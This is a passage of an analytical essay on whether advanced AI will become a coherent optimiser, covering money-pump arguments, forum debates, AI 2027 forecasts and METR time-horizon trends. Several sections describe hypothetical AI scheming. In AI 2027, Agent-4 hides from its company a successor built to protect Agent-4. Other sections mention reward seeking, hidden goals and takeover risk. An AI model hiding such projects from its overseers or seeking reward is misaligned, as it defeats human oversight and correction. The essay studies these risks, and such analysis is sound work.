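Another argument starts from preferences. Suppose an agent prefers tea to juice, coffee to tea, and juice to coffee, each strongly enough to pay 10 cents for a swap. If it starts with juice and a trader offers tea, then coffee, then juice again, the agent pays each time.

| Trade | Agent now has | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| Start | juice | 0 |
| Juice for tea | tea | 10 cents |
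| Tea for coffee | coffee | 20 cents |
| Coffee for juice | juice | 30 cents |

The agent is back where it began, but 30 cents poorer, and after 100 rounds it will have lost $30. The argument is that a capable agent would not waste resources this way, so it will not have preferences that allow it. An agent without such flaws behaves as if it were maximising the average value of a utility function. On this view, more capable systems will look increasingly like optimisers with one objective.

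The last step relies on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If an agent's preferences satisfy four conditions, some utility function represents them. The preferences must be complete, meaning that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. They must also be transitive, which rules out the cycle of drinks, and satisfy two conditions about gambles.

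The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that no theorem shows that agents must act as expected utility maximizers to avoid losses. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences meet certain conditions can be represented as maximizing expected utility, but not that an agent that violates those conditions will lose anything. Thornley argues that an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid such losses.

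For example, an agent might have no preference between a holiday in Rome and one in Lisbon. Adding $10 to the Rome trip doesn't change this, so the agent isn't exactly indifferent between the two. If it were, it would prefer Rome with the extra $10 to Lisbon. It does prefer Rome with $10 to Rome without. Someone could try to exploit the agent by offering Lisbon in exchange for Rome with $10, and then Rome alone in exchange for Lisbon. Neither swap goes against its preferences, but together they would cost it $10.

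Even with incomplete preferences, the agent can avoid the loss by never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up Rome with $10, it refuses Rome alone and goes to Lisbon. But its choice now depends on what it was offered earlier, so no single ranking of the holidays describes its behaviour.

A money pump requires a trader, so training would remove the agent's cyclic preferences among drinks only if the agent met such trades often enough for the losses to reduce its reward. The agent might also look ahead and refuse the first swap. Rohin Shah has pointed out that having a utility function need not make an agent ambitious. A robot that only twitches maximises a utility function that gives the highest value to a lifetime of twitching.

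One reply to Thornley is that an agent's conflicting parts have a reason to make a deal. An online commenter imagined two ferrets operating a person like a robot. One wants bagels, the other wants to argue on the internet, and each sometimes ruins the other's plans. Both would get more of what they want by agreeing on how to divide time and money, and the person would then act as if pursuing one combined objective. This is plausible for parts that can notice the waste, negotiate and keep to an agreement, but a rule that fires whenever a certain pattern appears can't do any of these things.

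Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had fewer preference cycles, which fits the prediction of the money-pump argument. But the models had not been losing money to traders, so the argument probably doesn't explain the decrease.

### Coherent minds and coherent tasks

The LessWrong user 1a3orn began a long exchange by questioning whether the push to build highly capable AI will also produce highly coherent AI, by which 1a3orn roughly meant AI that has no conflicting drives and always acts for the same purposes. People who want to become more capable earn money, take courses or befriend the powerful, while those who want to become more coherent go on long walks, reflect on what they really want or try different ways of living. Someone who devotes a lifetime to inner consistency may accomplish little else.

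1a3orn gave two further reasons:

- Coherence requires a system to know and modify itself, while capability mostly requires knowledge of the world, and a system with limited computation has to divide its effort between them.
- People and language models both learn to act through a huge amount of imitation and reinforcement, long before they can reflect on themselves. This leaves them with a tangled bundle of heuristics that neither they nor anyone else fully understands.

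Thane Ruthenis, an alignment researcher, replied that complicated tasks require coherence, whatever kind of mind performs them. Such a task may take thousands of actions in different fields over several months, and any process that completes it must aim all those actions at the same result. The longer and more varied the task, the more closely the process resembles an agent with that task as its goal. AI companies are trying hard to build systems that can do such tasks.

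1a3orn largely accepted this, and had raised a version of it in the original post. It leads to a distinction between a coherent process and a coherent set of weights, the parameters a network learns in training. A process is one run of a system, including its prompt, written reasoning, notes and tools, and it is coherent if its actions serve one result from beginning to end. The weights are coherent if the runs they produce serve the same result whatever the prompt.

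Suppose a landlord and a tenant each use a copy of the same model to negotiate the rent over three weeks. Throughout, one copy gathers evidence for a higher rent and the other for a lower one. Both processes are coherent, but the weights they share do not favour either result.

Ruthenis also argued that the weights could become coherent as a result. Only the parts of a mind that have long-term aims plan to keep other parts under control, so they should gradually come to dominate. 1a3orn thought that data and the environment shape minds more than this internal competition does. An environment might reward quick reactions, or other parts of the mind might unite against one that tried to take control.

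1a3orn argued that current models try to carry out each instruction and seldom look beyond it. For example, they do not scheme to be given more tasks, as a system that liked completing tasks might. A participant who had tested o3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet replied that some of the models' behaviour made sense only if they had preferences about what happened after the current task. Another participant, who trains models to keep secrets, expected that the secrets would remain easy to extract from smarter models, which would make it hard for those models to pursue a hidden goal consistently.

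The distinction between a process and its weights becomes less clear once systems have memory. *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* describes an imagined agent that compares products for a user. After each step, the agent asks why it was doing that step, which keeps it on track. It sorts reviews to judge the product, and judges the product to fulfil the user's request. It might then ask why it follows users' requests. Its training has made it pursue whatever goal it receives, but provides no clear answer to that question.

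If the agent reaches a conclusion and stores it in memory, later runs could start from that conclusion. An agent that accepts any goal could then turn into one that protects particular goals, a change the essay compares to a liquid becoming solid. As of September 2025, the essay's author had found no experiment that directly tested this, and admits that the agent might conclude that its goal is to follow instructions. Still, the argument describes how training that rewards only coherent processes could produce coherent weights, or at least a coherent system of weights and memory.

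### AI 2027 and its dates

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known forecast of near-term AGI, describes a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and become superhuman. The fictional system Agent-4 is already better at research than people, but it has "a sprawling collection of conflicting heuristics" and no simple goal. Because it can't easily tell which of its preferences are its real goals, it postpones the question and designs a successor, Agent-5, whose only goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4.

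In the scenario, a system made of heuristics deliberately creates a single objective because having one is useful to it, so the scenario does not assume that scale itself produces the objective. Agent-4 has to be coherent enough for its many copies to cooperate on this project and hide it from the company. 1a3orn considers that implausible because the scenario treats all the copies as one continuing process, whereas developers have little need to join separate runs together. The objection is weaker if developers build systems that keep learning from all their work.

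When the AI 2027 scenario appeared in April 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, but the dates by which they gave it a 50% chance were somewhat later. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that quantitative progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the jump from automated programming to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who both co-wrote the scenario, later raised the estimate to about 75%.

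Their forecasts have since moved earlier, as the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) show. The forecasts concern different milestones. One is an automated coder, a system so useful that a company would rather dismiss its human programmers than give it up. Another is a superhuman AI researcher, a system that a company would rather have by itself than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

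| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2027 the most likely year, medians later |
| About the start of 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median: late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median: mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo: 50% chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All the forecasters: probably in 2027 |

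In November, the forecasters also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) changed their minds most. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and attributed perhaps 80% of the speed-up to AI. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Under their most aggressive model, the chance of an effect that large by November had been less than 4%.

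The estimate is uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects other people's reactions. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and many others remain sceptical.

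Lifland and colleagues calculated dates in several ways. Extrapolating AI systems' "research taste", their skill at choosing what to investigate, gave July or September 2027. Extrapolating how much more productive employees say AI makes them gave mid-2028. Using the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated gave late 2027. These calculations depend on how much research AI can do or speed up. They would give the same date for a bundle of heuristics as for a system that searches or represents an explicit objective, if both did research equally well.

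Lifland and colleagues call for a pause because they think companies are not on track to align a superhuman researcher. The danger from such a system would depend partly on whether it had goals of its own and kept them from one project to the next.

*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) reports that the company has reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It plans for this system to work under human supervision, and people at the company still decide which ideas to pursue. The automated researcher is a less demanding milestone than the superhuman researcher in the table, so the two dates do not conflict.

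### What longer tasks show

The most widely cited trend behind such forecasts is the length of task that AI agents can complete. METR times human experts on a set of software tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI agents. An agent's 50% time horizon, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it, is the human working time at which the agent should succeed half the time. METR's standard analysis assumes that the log odds of success fall in a straight line as the logarithm of the task's length t increases:

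log(P / (1 − P)) = k (log h − log t)

Here P is the chance of success, h is the 50% horizon and k is how steeply P falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon, where P = 0.8, is h / 4^(1/k). If h is 12 hours and k is 0.8, the agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 2.1 hours.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes how fast the figures were rising early in 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about five hours. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had a horizon of about 12 hours, although the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the benchmark had few tasks that long. Cotra had predicted in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she considered her forecasts much too conservative.

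METR originally estimated that models' time horizons doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, reports that growth had sped up to about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially but that models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement. Models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

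The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes hardly differed in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

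The forecasters acknowledge that this measure has large weaknesses. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), they write that nobody knows which time horizon would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite one would. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations with data on how AI performs inside companies. At 80% success, horizons estimated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed in its own research and 41 times as long as Google's. The original AI 2027 scenario implied horizons more than 110 times as long. Real work is messier than benchmark tasks, so the benchmark may still be accurate for the tasks it contains, but the comparison shows that it is risky to predict a date for automated research from the benchmark alone.

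Longer horizons are good evidence of coherent processes in Ruthenis's sense, because an agent can't finish a 12-hour task if it keeps forgetting the task. They are much weaker evidence of search. If each minute of human work is one step and every step has the same small risk of a fatal error, as in the Tower of Hanoi calculation, a 12-hour horizon requires 99.90% accuracy per step and a 24-hour horizon requires 99.95%. Halving the error rate every few months would make horizons grow exponentially without any change of method. Agents that search for ways to repair their mistakes could produce the same trend.

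The shape of the success curve is not enough to distinguish these explanations. With a constant risk of a fatal error, the 80% horizon should be 32% of the 50% horizon, or 3.9 hours for the 12-hour agent. A shorter 80% horizon could mean that the risk is not constant, but it could also mean that some 2-hour tasks are much harder than others. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would have to look at what agents do after a mistake.

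The weakness in judgement also has two explanations. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. If systems rely on shortcuts learned in training, they should be weaker where training had no reliable score. But a system that searches also has to evaluate its options, and it will struggle if it can't tell useful evaluations from useless ones.

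### Three routes to AGI

Which answer a forecast favours depends on how it expects developers to reach AGI.

If larger pretrained models are enough to reach AGI, it will probably be mainly amortised. Millidge's argument about the limits of a dataset applies most directly in this case, because pretraining teaches a model to predict text. Such a model may still look ahead, as Claude does when it chooses a rhyme, and it can write out a search if prompted to. Its goals would mostly come from the prompt. Text prediction doesn't reward it for pursuing the same outcome in every document, since the documents have millions of authors who want different things.

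Longer reinforcement learning favours more search at inference time and much more coherent processes. Long tasks reward an agent for noticing that an approach has failed and trying another. Training also builds successful approaches into the weights, so an agent may go straight to one it once had to search for. The weights may also acquire a general goal, such as seeking reward. The RL dynamics framework predicts that this will become more likely as training gets more varied.

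*METR Time Horizons* argues that this route may soon slow down. Reinforcement learning grew quickly from a small share of the computation used for training. A company can raise that share from 1% to 10% without using much more computation in total, but a share of 50% can't grow tenfold. The essay therefore forecast a slower trend in 2026 or 2027, though its median forecast for AGI was still only three years away. METR's November update gives no sign that progress on checkable tasks has stopped, and automated research could lead to better use of the same computation.

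The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that language models will reach AGI and expects it to come from a new design that works more like the human brain. The system would learn a model of the world, generate possible plans and choose between them using an estimate, trained by rewards, of how good each one is. It would keep learning for as long as it runs.

This design favours direct optimisation with an explicit objective, because the system decides what to do by comparing the estimated value of plans. It would also use learned shortcuts to suggest plans and predict their results. Turner's argument that reward is not the optimisation target offers little reassurance, because he limited it to systems without this kind of planning. Byrnes expects such a system to be ruthless by default. He thinks human kindness depends on innate social drives, which developers would have to understand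 and reproduce.

People are the only existing example of a brain-like design, and as 1a3orn points out, they have conflicting drives and spend much of the day acting out of habit. Byrnes can answer that a developer could give a machine far fewer and simpler drives than evolution gave people. His view implies that a system could differ from people in how consistent its goals are, even if it learned in much the same way.

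### Why early dates make today's evidence more relevant

If AGI arrives in 2027, developers will have had little time to invent, test and scale an entirely new design. It will probably descend from today's transformers and today's reinforcement learning. Suppose the chance of this is 90% if AGI arrives by the end of 2028 and 40% if it arrives later. Someone who gives the early date a probability of q should expect current designs to lead to AGI with probability

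0.9q + 0.4(1 − q)

This is 50% if q is 20%, and 75% if q is 70%. So people who expect AGI soon have more reason to study current models to learn what AGI will be like.

Even if AGI arrives soon, findings about current models may not apply to it. If AI progresses 1.7 times as fast as it has historically, two years would bring as much progress as 3.4 years did before. The small Llama models that do arithmetic with a bag of heuristics, and the version of o3 that followed its grader's preferences, are already well behind the best systems. Results about what a fixed number of layers can compute should carry over to any future transformer. But how often a model seeks reward or contradicts itself depends on its training, so researchers would have to measure these rates again in each generation.

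Automated research also makes it less safe to assume that AGI arriving soon would have a familiar design. A system made from a language model could discover the brain-like algorithm that Byrnes expects, perhaps within months. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe a similar possibility, in which Agent-4 deliberately gives its successor a simpler goal than its own. In both cases, people who studied the system doing the research would learn little about how its successor chooses actions, though they might learn what kind of successor it tends to build.
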